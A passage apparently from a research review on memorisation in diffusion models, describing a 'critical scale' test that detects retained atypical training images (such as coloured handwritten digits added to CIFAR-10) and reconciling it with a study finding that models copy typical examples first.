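A model can retain pictures unlike the rest of its training set without generating them. To detect this, López Amado and colleagues feed a picture into the model at a fixed noise level, feed the result back in, and check whether it stays close to the original. The highest noise level at which it does so is the picture's *critical scale*. They added pictures from other collections to 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, repeating each added picture between 1 and 32 times, and generated 100,000 pictures with each model. The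 models generated copies only of added pictures that had occurred at least about eight times. But among the coloured handwritten digits, the most unusual additions, the critical scale flagged 8 of the 12 that had occurred only once, at a false-positive rate of 5%.

This appears to conflict with the finding of Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues that models copy typical examples first, both in the artificial grammar and in a set of 10,000 celebrity faces, but the two studies measured different things. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues recorded when an example first appeared in the output, which depends on how likely the model is to generate it. A model can store an unusual picture firmly and still be unlikely to generate it even once in 100,000 attempts.

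In these diffusion experiments, the coloured digits are the closest counterpart to the letter "A". A model trained for the same number of steps on 10,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures produced no copies, and its critical scales were no higher for training pictures than for new ones, so by both measures it had not memorised typical pictures. Yet similar models retained most of the digits that they had been given once. López Amado and colleagues again trained for a fixed 15,000 steps, so it is unknown whether a model stopped at its validation minimum would already have stored the digits.
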